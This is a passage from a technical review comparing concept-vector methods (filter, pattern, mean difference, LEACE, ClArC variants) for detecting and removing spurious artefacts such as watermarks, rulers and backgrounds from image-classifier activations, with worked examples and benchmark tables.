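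They made counterfactual pairs for each dataset by adding the timestamp, increasing the brightness, or swapping the bird's defining part for another. The change in activation within a pair is the true direction for that picture. Their alignment score is the average cosine similarity between the concept vector and these directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. They also measured the AUC of each vector.

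The pattern vector was significantly better aligned with the true direction than the SVM's filter vector at all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 and on all three datasets. The filter vector had the higher AUC. The same trends held for ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, and for filter vectors from lasso, ridge and logistic regression. Rescaling the activations brought the filter vectors closer to the true direction but did not close the gap.

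Visualizations of individual neurons supported the same conclusion. The neurons with the largest weights in the pattern vector responded to the timestamp, while the filter vector also gave large weights to neurons that responded to other things.

In FunnyBirds, the defining part is the only valid clue to the class, so a TCAV score near 0.5, which indicates no influence, must be wrong. Pattern vectors gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks. Filter vectors gave scores closer to 0.5 in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. Pattern vectors also did better than filter vectors in most of the tests that used concept vectors to correct a network.

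These datasets come close to the conditions of the theory, especially FunnyBirds, where the other parts vary at random. The timestamps fit less clearly because they appear only on melanomas. Comparing stamped melanomas with unstamped ones would isolate the timestamp. If the unstamped images were of all kinds, the vector would also encode melanoma, and steering would remove some of the information the classifier needs.

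### Which data favour which vector

The only systematic error in the mean difference is the confounding term. The linear discriminant multiplies the whole mean difference by Σ⁻¹. This shrinks the contribution of an artefact that appears in only some pictures of each set, but it also turns the vector away from the concept when noise along the concept's direction is correlated with noise along other directions.

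The mean difference is therefore the better choice when the artefact is equally common in both sets, or when the examples are counterfactual pairs, which differ only in the concept. Such pairs can often be made for a known watermark, but rarely for a collection of photographs of webbed feet. A filter vector may absorb less of the watermark than the mean difference if the collection contains enough exceptions to the correlation, but both absorb it if there are no exceptions.

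The filter's advantage also requires the watermark's variation to be large relative to the noise. If the noise variance in the invented example were 4 instead of 0.25, the discriminant would be 46 degrees off, hardly better than the mean difference.

The number of example images also matters. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) computed vectors for everyday objects in a ResNet50 with 10 to 250 examples per set. With 10 examples, filter and pattern vectors were almost identical. With more, the filter vectors became steadily better at classification, while the pattern vectors were accurate early but did not improve. They attribute this to averaging. If a spurious feature appears in 99 of 100 concept images, the one exception barely changes the average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to accommodate it.

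They suggest that pattern vectors may be suitable for removing biases because these vectors capture everything correlated with the target, though that would include any correlated features the classifier needs.

Pahde and colleagues themselves recommend filter vectors for deciding whether a picture contains a concept, as opposed to changing how much of the concept the activation contains.

### Probe accuracy does not establish alignment

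Many studies judge a concept vector by its accuracy as a probe, a classifier that separates new images with the concept from images without it. In the invented example, this test would wrongly rank the discriminant, with an AUC of 0.95, above the correct direction, with 0.92, because the watermark provides extra evidence about the label. A vector for the watermark alone reaches 0.80. If half the test images in each set had the watermark, the correct direction would stay at 0.92, but the discriminant would fall to 0.87, the mean difference to 0.68 and the watermark vector to 0.50, no better than chance.

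Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe performs when none of its positive training images contain the concept. They took 148 objects, such as cars, dogs and buildings, and trained a standard probe for each on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then ran each probe on more images without the object and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing it. These false positives served as the "concept" images for a second probe.

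The standard probes were 81% accurate on average, and the probes trained on false positives were 74% accurate at detecting the same objects, where guessing would give 50%. The two vectors for an object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the standard vectors for "sink" and "toilet", objects that tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

Part of that resemblance comes from the experiment's design, because the first probe selected the images used to train the second. Some of the shared features may also be legitimate. A false positive for "dog" can be another furry animal, and fur is a real property of dogs even though cats have it too. The experiment shows that a probe can be fairly accurate without examples of its concept, but it doesn't measure how much of an ordinary vector is spurious.

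In a second test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cut the objects out of the test images and put them on random backgrounds that did not contain the object. They also calculated the share of positive evidence for the object that came from the part of the image it occupied. Besides filter and pattern vectors, they tried segmentation vectors, which they trained to reproduce the object's outline. "Pooled" versions give a feature the same weight wherever it appears in the image.

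| Vector | Accuracy, original images (%) | Accuracy, random backgrounds (%) | Evidence from the object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter (logistic regression) | 82.9 | 55.1 | 16.1 |
| Pattern | 80.4 | 53.5 | 14.3 |
| Segmentation | 63.3 | 59.0 | 23.1 |
| Filter, pooled | 84.8 | 57.1 | 18.6 |
| Pattern, pooled | 82.3 | 53.9 | 15.5 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 72.8 | 60.7 | 22.5 |

The vectors that were least accurate on ordinary images were the most accurate on random backgrounds. Pattern vectors did slightly worse than filter vectors there, as the derivation would predict for scenery that appears with an object in most but not all pictures. The drop to near chance probably overstates the vectors' reliance on scenery, since a cut-out car on a random background is also unusual in other ways. The test covered natural backgrounds, such as roads behind cars, but not watermarks.

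A concept vector can also encode position. The vectors for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Pooling made this much less common.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) controlled the correlation directly by generating three sets of images of coloured, textured shapes. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first set and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

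They also found that vectors for mutually exclusive concepts tended to point away from each other, so that "red" partly meant "not blue" and "not green". A negative frequency gap would produce this pattern.

The correlation also changed the explanations. When all combinations were equally likely, only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". When only triangles could be red, "red" also had a high score. The network still classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, whatever their colour. Nicolson and colleagues conclude from this that it probably did not use red and that the high score came from the overlap between the vectors. However, the network could have treated red as weak extra evidence for a triangle without making a mistake, so the score may partly reflect its use of red.

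A concept vector's meaning can also change between layers even when its accuracy is high. In the same synthetic data, the vectors for shapes were more than 93% accurate at every layer tested, yet the TCAV scores for "cross" and the class "solid red squares" indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept. If so, this problem is separate from confounding, but probe accuracy did not reveal it either.

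Their medical case shows that changing the comparison images can raise a probe's accuracy while making its concept vector harder to interpret. They trained a ResNet50 to detect melanoma and computed vectors for clinical features, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, and for three possible confounders: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. With random comparison images, probes for the clinical features were only 50–65% accurate. With images that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to 60–75%.

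The vectors for opposite features often resembled each other more than they resembled any other vector. The vector for "regular blood vessels", for example, had a positive similarity only to the one for "irregular blood vessels". Nicolson and colleagues think this happened because the two features shared a comparison set. Both mean-difference vectors subtract the same average, so anything unusual about the comparison images could enter both. The researchers concluded that the vectors did not represent the features they were named after. Probes for the rulers, dark corners and dark borders were 80–90% accurate, so a user who kept only the most accurate vectors would have kept the artefacts.

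## What removing a direction takes away and what it leaves

A concept vector can remove a watermark only if it points in the direction the watermark shifts activations. A vector that points in a different direction can still detect the watermark almost perfectly, but removing that vector's direction can leave much of the watermark in place, even if the example images contain no confounder.

### A vector that detects a watermark and removes half of it

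In an invented example, a watermark shifts an activation of two numbers by (1, 1). The first number has a noise variance of 0.01, and the second has a noise variance of 1. The head adds the two numbers, so the watermark raises its output by 2.

The linear discriminant divides each entry of the mean difference by that number's variance, which gives (100, 1). It relies almost entirely on the first number, where the watermark stands out clearly from the noise, and its AUC for detecting the watermark is above 0.999. Projection subtracts the part of the shift that lies along this vector:

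(1, 1) − (101 / 10,001)(100, 1) ≈ (−0.01, 0.99).

Here 101 is the dot product of the shift and the vector, and 10,001 is the vector's squared length. The head adds the two remaining numbers, so the watermark still raises its output by about 0.98. Projecting out the mean difference, (1, 1), reduces the effect to 0, even though the mean difference is the worse detector, with an AUC of 0.92.

More generally, if the vector is at an angle θ to the watermark's shift, projection leaves a share sin θ of the shift's length. The discriminant is 44 degrees off and leaves 70%. How much of the remainder affects the prediction depends on the head. For a linear head with weights w, a shift a and a vector v of length 1, the remaining effect is

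w·a − (v·a)(v·w).

After this edit, the watermark would barely affect a head that used only the first number, but it would keep 99% of its effect on a head that used only the second.

Vectors computed from trained networks can be further off. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, made counterfactual pairs by adding a green box to synthetic birds and a bright reflection to pictures of skin lesions. They then compared concept vectors with the change in activation within each pair, using a ResNet18:

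| Vector and its examples | Cosine similarity, green box | Cosine similarity, reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern, counterfactual pairs | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Pattern, ordinary dataset pictures | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Filter, counterfactual pairs | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Filter, ordinary dataset pictures | 0.04 | 0.33 |

Removing a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.62 to a picture's shift leaves 79% of that shift's length. Some of the mismatch arises because the green box can hide a bird's beak, so the two pictures in a pair differ in more than the box.

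Even a vector perfectly aligned with the watermark's direction can remove too much. In the invented example, the head's output depends only on the activations' component along (1, 1), which is also the watermark's direction. Projecting out the mean difference therefore makes the output the same for every picture. A real head would have hundreds of other dimensions as input, but it would still lose any information it had used along that direction.

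### Zero is not the value of a clean image

Plain projection, h′ = h − (v·h)v, sets every activation's component along v to zero. This caused no trouble for the landbirds in the first bird example, because a clean landbird had the activation (0, 0). In real models, a clean image's activation rarely has a zero component along v.

Suppose clean images average 5 along the vector v and watermarked images average 7. Projection sets both averages to 0, which closes the gap but leaves both groups at a value that may never have occurred in the head's training. If the head's output rises by 1 for each unit along v, the watermark had raised the output by 2 on average, and projection lowers the output for clean images by 5 on average.

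The remedy is to project to the clean average, as Anders and colleagues do in Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC). With μ⁻ for the average activation of images without the artefact, the edit is

h′ = h − (v·(h − μ⁻))v.

Every image now gets the value 5. The average clean image stays where it was, and the watermarked ones move by 2. The only extra step is computing one average.

The two edits differ by 5v for every image. In a one-layer head, this difference only changes each class's offset, so retraining the offsets would correct it. In a head with more layers, it can also change how the head responds to other features. Zaigrajew and colleagues use the plain version in their benchmark.

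Even with centring, P-ClArC changes a clean image whose value along v is 6 for a legitimate reason, moving it to 5. The method assumes that clean images do not vary along v, but Bareeva and colleagues found considerable variation in the two ResNet18 networks. Values were high along the green-box vector for clean images of one bird class, and along the reflection vector for clean skin images with pale skin or white patches. Such patches could matter for the diagnosis.

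With several artefacts, projecting out their vectors one after another can bring back part of the first, unless the vectors are perpendicular. Bareeva and colleagues therefore remove the whole space that the vectors span. If V is the matrix with the vectors as its columns, the edit becomes

h′ = h − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(h − μ⁻).

This deletes one dimension per artefact, so any information the classifier needs from those dimensions goes too.

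### Affine erasure and repeated projection

In the invented example, the discriminant measures the watermark well but subtracts it in the wrong direction. The mean difference has the right direction but is a noisy measure, so it also takes away variation that has nothing to do with the watermark. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a method from research on language models, combines them. With d for the mean difference, f = Σ⁻¹d for the discriminant and μ for the average over all images, its edit for a single artefact is

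h′ = h − d (f·(h − μ)) / (f·d).

The discriminant estimates how much of the watermark an image contains, and the edit subtracts that much of the mean difference. This edit is affine, meaning it is a linear map plus a constant. In the example, it reduces the watermark's effect on the head from 2 to 0, as projection along the mean difference does. But on clean images, the head's output after the edit still has a correlation of 0.98 with its output before, whereas projection makes the output constant.

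After this edit, the images with and without the watermark have the same average activation. A linear classifier trained to detect the watermark from the edited activations therefore cannot do better, on the usual training losses, than one that always gives the same answer. Among all affine edits with this property, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. A two-layer head could still detect the watermark if the watermark changed the spread of the activations as well as their average. The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to compute the averages and covariances. For activations with 768 numbers, the covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, so 500 images per set give only a rough estimate.

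Nor does LEACE solve the problem of confounded examples, because it equalises everything that d has absorbed.

The average used for centring also affects the result. The standard formula uses the average of all images, so if half of them have the watermark, both groups in the earlier example end up at 6. Using the average of the clean images instead puts both groups at 5, and the guarantee still holds.

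In iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the user trains a linear classifier to detect the watermark, projects its weight vector out of the activations, and trains a new classifier on what remains. The user repeats this until the latest classifier does no better than chance. A linear classifier of the chosen kind can then no longer detect the watermark in the training activations, though a nonlinear one might.

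Each round removes one dimension from the activation. In the invented example, removing the discriminant leaves enough information about the watermark for a second classifier to reach an AUC of 0.76. Removing that classifier's vector as well deletes the only remaining dimension, along with everything else the activation contained. A 768-number activation loses a much smaller share of its dimensions per round, but Bareeva and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that INLP can remove features needed for the task.

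### Fine-tuning against the direction

Another approach leaves the activations alone and trains the network to stop responding to them along v. Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) fine-tunes the classifier with the loss

L = L_class + λ(∇g(h)·v)²,

where L_class is the usual classification loss and g is the head's output. The term in brackets is the sensitivity that TCAV measures, so the penalty is large when a small step along v would change the output. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A user can also restrict the penalty to certain classes, which a single projection for all images cannot do.

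RR-ClArC changes the network's weights, so it is not steering in the strict sense. It needs training data and computing time, but training lets the network compensate for what it loses by relying more on other features.

The gradient penalty still depends on having the right vector. In a linear head the gradient is the weight vector, so the penalty pushes the weights towards being perpendicular to v. With the discriminant from the invented example, the smallest weight change that satisfies the penalty leaves the watermark's effect at 0.98, the same as projection does.

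Pahde and colleagues used RR-ClArC to compare filter and pattern vectors. They corrected networks that had learned to rely on the brightening in X-rays or the timestamps in melanoma images, then tested them on clean images and on images that all had the artefact. The filter column below gives the best result from four kinds of linear classifier.

| Network and artefact | With artefact: before (%) | With artefact: best filter (%) | With artefact: pattern (%) | Clean: before (%) | Clean: pattern (%) |
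|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, brightness | 50 | 70 | 75 | 78 | 78 |
| VGG16, timestamp | 28 | 37 | 69 | 82 | 80 |
| ResNet18, brightness | 48 | 74 | 67 | 76 | 75 |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 54 | 60 | 73 | 84 | 76 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 46 | 50 | 61 | 79 | 74 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 55 | 55 | 61 | 87 | 86 |

The timestamp lowered VGG16's score by 54 points. Removing the pattern vector's direction restored 41 of those points, while removing the best filter vector's direction restored 9. In heat maps, the share of relevance on the timestamp also fell more with the pattern vector (from 62% to 26%) than with the best filter vector (to 54%).

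In ResNet18, the pattern vector gained 19 points on stamped pictures but lost 8 on clean ones. On brightened X-rays in the same network, the filter vector from logistic regression did better than the pattern vector. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may be correlated with the artefact's direction in that case.

Results for the artefacts already present in the skin-cancer data were much weaker. In VGG16, the pattern vector raised accuracy from 75% to 79% on pictures with pasted-in plasters and from 72% to 79% on those with rulers, but did not help with skin markings. In EfficientNet-B0, correcting for plasters lowered accuracy by 3 points on both clean and altered pictures. The plasters had lowered that network's accuracy by only 5 points, so there was little to gain. Pahde and colleagues cut out and pasted the artefacts automatically, which introduces errors into the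 test.

### Correcting only some images

Projection changes every image, including the many that have no watermark. It can also remove useful information, because an artefact for one class may be good evidence for another. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises horses partly by the striped hurdles they jump over. Suppressing stripes would help with horses but harm the recognition of zebras.

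R-ClArC, the reactive version of P-ClArC, first runs the classifier normally. Only if a condition holds does it apply P-ClArC and recompute the prediction from the edited activation. Three conditions were tested: the classifier has predicted a class associated with the artefact, a separate detector has found the artefact, or both.

In the first test, Bareeva and colleagues planted a backdoor by putting a green box into a third of the training pictures of class 0, a class of synthetic birds, and relabelling those pictures as class 1. The resulting ResNet18 was 98.8% accurate on clean pictures and 12.1% accurate on pictures with the box. P-ClArC raised accuracy on pictures with the box to 100% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures to 40.1%. A network that assigned every picture to class 0, the true class of all the pictures with the box, would get the same scores. Correcting only when the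 detector found the box gave 97.6% accuracy on clean pictures and 97.0% on pictures with the box.

In the other two networks, the reactive version avoided the damage done by P-ClArC but did not repair the fault. Judging by its scores, VGG16 assigned every picture to class 1 after P-ClArC. Requiring both conditions restored clean accuracy to 98.8% but left accuracy on pictures with the box at 27.3%, the same as before the correction. That accuracy could not change, because an edit that always produces class 1 has no effect when it applies only to pictures already assigned to class 1. EfficientNet-B0 also ended with the same accuracies as before the correction.

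In a second set of bird pictures, each of ten background objects appeared with only one of the ten classes. Removing all ten directions with P-ClArC reduced accuracy on clean pictures to between 4% and 11%, about what guessing would give. With both conditions, accuracy on these pictures stayed between 83% and 93%. However, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on pictures containing the objects fell from 97.0% to 1.5%, so the edit can still do harm when it is limited to suspect images.

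The third test used the skin-cancer pictures and three artefacts found in them: plasters, skin markings and reflections. Each cell below gives accuracy on clean pictures, then accuracy on a test set with a reflection added to every picture.

| Correction | ResNet18 (%) | VGG16 (%) | EfficientNet-B0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 / 50.1 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
| P-ClArC on all images | 61.0 / 45.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
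| Only if an associated class is predicted | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
| Only if the artefact is detected | 83.0 / 46.2 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 83.5 / 59.8 |
| Only if both hold | 83.0 / 50.3 | 79.2 / 27.4 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

P-ClArC lowered performance on clean pictures by 16 to 34 points, even though it projected to the clean average and used pattern vectors from counterfactual pairs. The reactive versions avoided most or all of this loss. On the pictures with reflections, only the class condition clearly improved all three networks. VGG16 did best when P-ClArC was applied to every image, which makes sense because every image in that test set has the artefact. A perfect detector would also have triggered a correction each time, but Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions sometimes fail to do so.

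### A comparison with scarce data

These studies mostly compared variants of one family of methods. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, set P-ClArC and RR-ClArC against three methods that do not use concept vectors:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of pictures from every combination of class and artefact.
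- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) is the reweighting method that Li and colleagues tried on the car pictures.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to alter each picture until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then checks whether the true class has changed. If only the artefact has, the altered picture joins the training set with its original label.

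They applied all five to the same ResNet-18 networks, trained from scratch on small datasets. In one dataset, the networks classify celebrity photographs as smiling or not smiling. Every photograph has a watermark in the corner, which tends to be more opaque when the face is smiling. The other datasets pair hair colour with gender, breast-cancer tissue with the colour cast of the hospital's images, the maturity of ovarian follicles with their size, and the brightness of a small square with that of its background.

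Every dataset except the follicle one had 800 training and 200 validation pictures. In the symmetric version, 98% of the pictures in each class had that class's usual form of the confounder. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly and the other was split 98% to 2%. Each rare combination of class and confounder therefore had only eight training and two validation pictures, far fewer than in most earlier tests of DFR and Group DRO.

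The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and confounder. All the methods except CFKD had the true confounder labels, and both ClArC methods computed their vectors from pictures of a single class.

| Dataset | Before (%) | DFR (%) | Group DRO (%) | P-ClArC (%) | RR-ClArC (%) | CFKD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, watermark (symmetric) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
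| Smiling, watermark (asymmetric) | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Squares, background (symmetric) | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Squares, background (asymmetric) | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Blond hair, gender (symmetric) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Blond hair, gender (asymmetric) | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Cancer tissue, hospital (symmetric) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
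| Cancer tissue, hospital (asymmetric) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Follicles, size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine cases and RR-ClArC in two. P-ClArC was rarely near the top, but it was the only one of the three to improve the average in every case. On the watermarked faces, however, its average obscures low accuracy on the worst combination, which rose only from 1.0% to 14.3% in the asymmetric version, compared with 65.4% for RR-ClArC and 84.4% for CFKD.

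Delzer and Bender found steady gains from P-ClArC, while Bareeva and colleagues reported damage. The results probably differ because Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the network after inserting the projection, and searched for the best layer and type of vector. They froze the layers before the projection, because retraining those could move the confounder to a direction that the projection does not cover. Their results therefore provide little evidence about projection alone at inference time, and they did not test LEACE, INLP or R-ClArC.

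CFKD's lead also needs qualifying, because the method used information that the others did not have. It requires no confounder labels, but a teacher must judge four altered versions of every picture, and the experiments used a network trained on balanced data as a stand-in for a human expert. CFKD also needed the most resources to run, and Bender had led the work that introduced it. DFR's inventors recommend retraining on new pictures, but on every dataset except the follicles it had to reuse 32 pictures from the training set. The networks usually classified these perfectly already, so the retraining had little to correct.

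Delzer and Bender then replaced the true confounder labels with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), the method of grouping heat maps that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used on the horse photographs. SpRAy worked well on the squares but produced no usable labels for hair colour or for the asymmetric version of the watermarked faces. Automatic clustering almost never succeeded, so they had to draw the groups by hand on a plot.

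In the symmetric version of the faces, SpRAy grouped 30 pictures as unsmiling with a bold watermark, but only six of them had one. With these labels, P-ClArC's average fell slightly, from 65.9% to 64.6%, while RR-ClArC's fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. Label errors cannot fully explain this difference, because both methods depend on the same kind of vector. On the symmetric squares, where the labels were almost perfect, RR-ClArC's average rose from 79.6% to 86.8%. Delzer and Bender attribute much of this instability to the validation sets, which had only two pictures for each rare combination, so a difference of one picture can change which version of a corrected network the user keeps.

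## When concepts occur together in natural images

In a watermark test, Zaigrajew and colleagues printed misleading words on photographs, which made classifiers less accurate, and measured how much of the lost accuracy projection recovered. With vectors computed from counterfactual pairs, the mean difference generally recovered more than the SVM's filter vector. On photographs of faces, the SVM does much better than the mean difference, although on a different measure. This may be because natural features, such as moustaches, rarely vary independently of everything else in a picture.

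### How often the concepts coincide

CelebA is a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities with labels for 40 attributes, such as "smiling" and "bald". It has no classification task of its own, so Zaigrajew and colleagues train the head to predict the label "male" and compute concept vectors for the other 39 attributes. In the training set, all but about three of the 6,642 faces with a moustache (99.96%) have the label "male".

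A high percentage does not by itself mean that a vector will be badly confounded. What matters for the mean difference is the frequency gap, which follows from the benchmark's counts:

| Concept | Co-occurring label | Frequency with the concept (%) | Frequency without it (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necktie | Male | 99.8 | 37.4 | 62 |
| Moustache | Male | 99.96 | 39.5 | 60 |
| Eyeglasses | Male | 79.4 | 39.3 | 40 |
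| Lipstick | No beard | 99.9 | 68.8 | 31 |
| Smiling | No beard | 87.8 | 79.3 | 8 |

Most smiling faces have no beard, but the same is true of most other faces, so the rate of beards differs little between the two groups. With random comparison faces, the mean difference for "moustache" should contain about 60% of the shift for "male". In this case, "male" is also the attribute the classifier head has to predict.

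The second dataset comes from ISIC, a public archive of skin-lesion photographs. Zaigrajew and colleagues use a "trap" version, in which the links between artefacts and diagnosis reverse from the training photographs to the test photographs. The table gives the percentage of photographs with each artefact.

| Artefact | Benign, training (%) | Malignant, training (%) | Benign, test (%) | Malignant, test (%) |
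|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 31 | 81 | 86 | 8 |
| Dark corner | 27 | 61 | 55 | 7 |
| Hair | 72 | 41 | 34 | 75 |
| Gel bubble | 58 | 35 | 27 | 84 |

Here the concepts are artefacts that a user would want to remove, and the danger is removing too much. About 40% of the training pictures with a ruler show a malignant lesion, compared with 6% of those without a ruler. The mean difference for "ruler" should therefore contain about a third of the shift for malignancy.

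### Two measures of entanglement

Nicolson and colleagues call a concept vector entangled if it also represents another concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues measure entanglement in two ways, using vectors of length 1.

Maximum similarity compares a concept's vector with those of all the other concepts in the dataset and keeps the highest cosine similarity:

MS(v_c) = max over j ≠ c of v_c·v_j.

Lower values indicate more distinct vectors. But the formula uses signed similarity, so two vectors that point in opposite directions get a low score even though projecting out one would affect the other.

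Cross-concept robustness tests whether a vector still detects its concept after projection along another concept's vector:

CCR(v_c) = min over j ≠ c of AUC(v_c | h − (v_j·h)v_j) / AUC(v_c | h).

A value of 1 means that removing any one other concept does not make detection worse. If the AUC falls from 0.83 to 0.50, which is chance level, the value is 0.60.

The two measures are related. After the projection, an activation's score along v_c is

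v_c·h − (v_j·h)(v_c·v_j),

which differs from the original score only if the two vectors are not perpendicular. Zaigrajew and colleagues accordingly found that robustness fell only for pairs of strongly similar or strongly opposed vectors, though one vector in a pair could suffer more than the other.

Both measures record the worst case, so they tend to look worse when there are more concepts to compare. Each CelebA vector is compared with 38 others and each ISIC vector with only three, so comparing values between the two datasets is misleading.

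### Results on faces

The table shows averages over the 39 CelebA concepts. Collateral damage is the accuracy lost on faces without the concept, in percentage points. The first three columns of numbers are for DINOv2.

| Vector | AUC | Maximum similarity | Robustness | Damage, DINOv2 | Damage, CLIP | Damage, SigLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
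| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| AurA | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Mean difference | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 15.3 | 17.6 | 11.3 |
| Median difference | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 14.8 | 18.3 | 11.3 |
| PCA | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 8.26 | 49.5 | 32.9 |
| LAT | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 2.77 | 33.9 | 25.1 |

The gap between the SVM and the mean difference is much larger than the uncertainty. On DINOv2, the mean difference causes 15.3 ± 4.8 points of damage and the SVM causes 0.02 ± 0.02 (± two standard errors across concepts). The other backbones show the same pattern in similarity, which is 0.35 on CLIP and 0.32 on SigLIP-2 for the SVM, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for the mean difference.

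The SVM is also the better detector. Two nonlinear classifiers matched its AUC of 0.88 on DINOv2, so the SVM loses little by being linear.

PCA doesn't use the labels and finds nearly the same direction whatever the concept, which explains its similarity of 0.96. On CLIP, projecting out that direction lowers accuracy by 49.5 points, enough to bring even a perfect two-class head down to about chance.

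Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found similar entanglement in other networks. They computed pattern vectors, which equal mean differences up to scale, for all 40 CelebA attributes in a VGG16 and a ResNet18. The vectors formed two blocks, one for attributes more common among men and one for those more common among women. Vectors tended to point in similar directions within a block and in opposite directions across blocks.

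They also added the "necktie" vector to a face's activation and used a generative model to turn the edited activation back into a picture. The new picture had a necktie, but also a moustache and eyeglasses. All three attributes are much more common among the men in CelebA than among the women. These examples are only illustrations, but they show that adding the vector for a wanted concept can also add its confounders.

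### Results on skin lesions

The ISIC results rest on four artefacts, because the others appear in too few training pictures. The ranges are again two standard errors.

| Vector | Maximum similarity, DINOv2 | Robustness, DINOv2 | Damage, DINOv2 | Damage, CLIP | Damage, SigLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.07 ± 0.04 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 1.55 ± 2.26 | 4.14 ± 3.63 | 1.67 ± 2.31 |
| Logistic regression | 0.09 ± 0.03 | 0.97 ± 0.04 | 2.30 ± 2.75 | 4.65 ± 3.98 | 1.76 ± 2.63 |
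| AurA | 0.62 ± 0.18 | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 6.13 ± 4.46 | 2.76 ± 4.58 | 3.35 ± 5.45 |
| Mean difference | 0.50 ± 0.25 | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 9.02 ± 6.67 | 4.36 ± 8.19 | 7.70 ± 10.6 |
| Median difference | 0.51 ± 0.30 | 0.94 ± 0.06 | 10.1 ± 5.77 | 2.78 ± 7.52 | 8.44 ± 10.5 |
| PCA | 0.64 ± 0.71 | 0.74 ± 0.26 | 12.9 ± 4.11 | 2.50 ± 1.80 | 1.91 ± 3.62 |
| LAT | 0.51 ± 0.92 | 0.43 ± 0.21 | 9.96 ± 5.11 | 2.70 ± 1.62 | 1.27 ± 3.07 |

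The SVM's vectors are clearly more distinct from each other than the mean differences are. The evidence that the SVM does less damage is much weaker. Its average damage is lower on DINOv2 and SigLIP-2, but the ranges overlap, and on CLIP the two methods are about equal. With only four values, a range of two standard errors gives about 86% confidence instead of the usual 95%.

The reversed correlations make damage harder to interpret. A head that has learned to associate rulers with malignancy is more likely to classify a lesion as benign when the ruler is missing. That worked in training, but about 61% of the ruler-free test pictures show malignant lesions. Projecting out the ruler's direction could therefore raise accuracy on these pictures, and an edit that had no effect on them would leave the error in place. Zaigrajew and colleagues report damage as an absolute value, which doesn't show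 whether accuracy rose or fell.

### Animals on unfamiliar backgrounds

CounterAnimal contains photographs of animals on typical and unusual backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. In the version that Zaigrajew and colleagues use, each of 37 kinds of animal appears on one type of background in the training pictures and on a different one in the 4,679 test pictures. A head can therefore learn the background instead of the animal.

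They first trained a head on the original CLIP activations, then projected out the vectors for all the backgrounds and trained a second head on the result. The last two columns show how much better or worse the second head did than the first on the test pictures. F1 combines precision and recall.

| Vector | AUC for backgrounds | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
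| AurA | 0.97 | +2.4 | +2.2 |
| Median difference | 0.96 | +2.2 | +2.3 |
| SVM | 1.00 | +1.9 | +1.9 |
| Logistic regression | 1.00 | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| Mean difference | 0.97 | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| PCA | 0.73 | −0.66 | −0.71 |
| LAT | 0.60 | −1.8 | −1.8 |

The SVM and logistic regression detected the backgrounds perfectly but did not gain the most. But the differences among the top five are small. AurA's half-point lead over the SVM amounts to about 23 pictures, and the results have no error ranges.

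This test measures a benefit from removal, which the CelebA and ISIC tests do not. But it is not strictly steering, because the second head can learn to compensate for what the projection removed.

### Why the ranking may reverse

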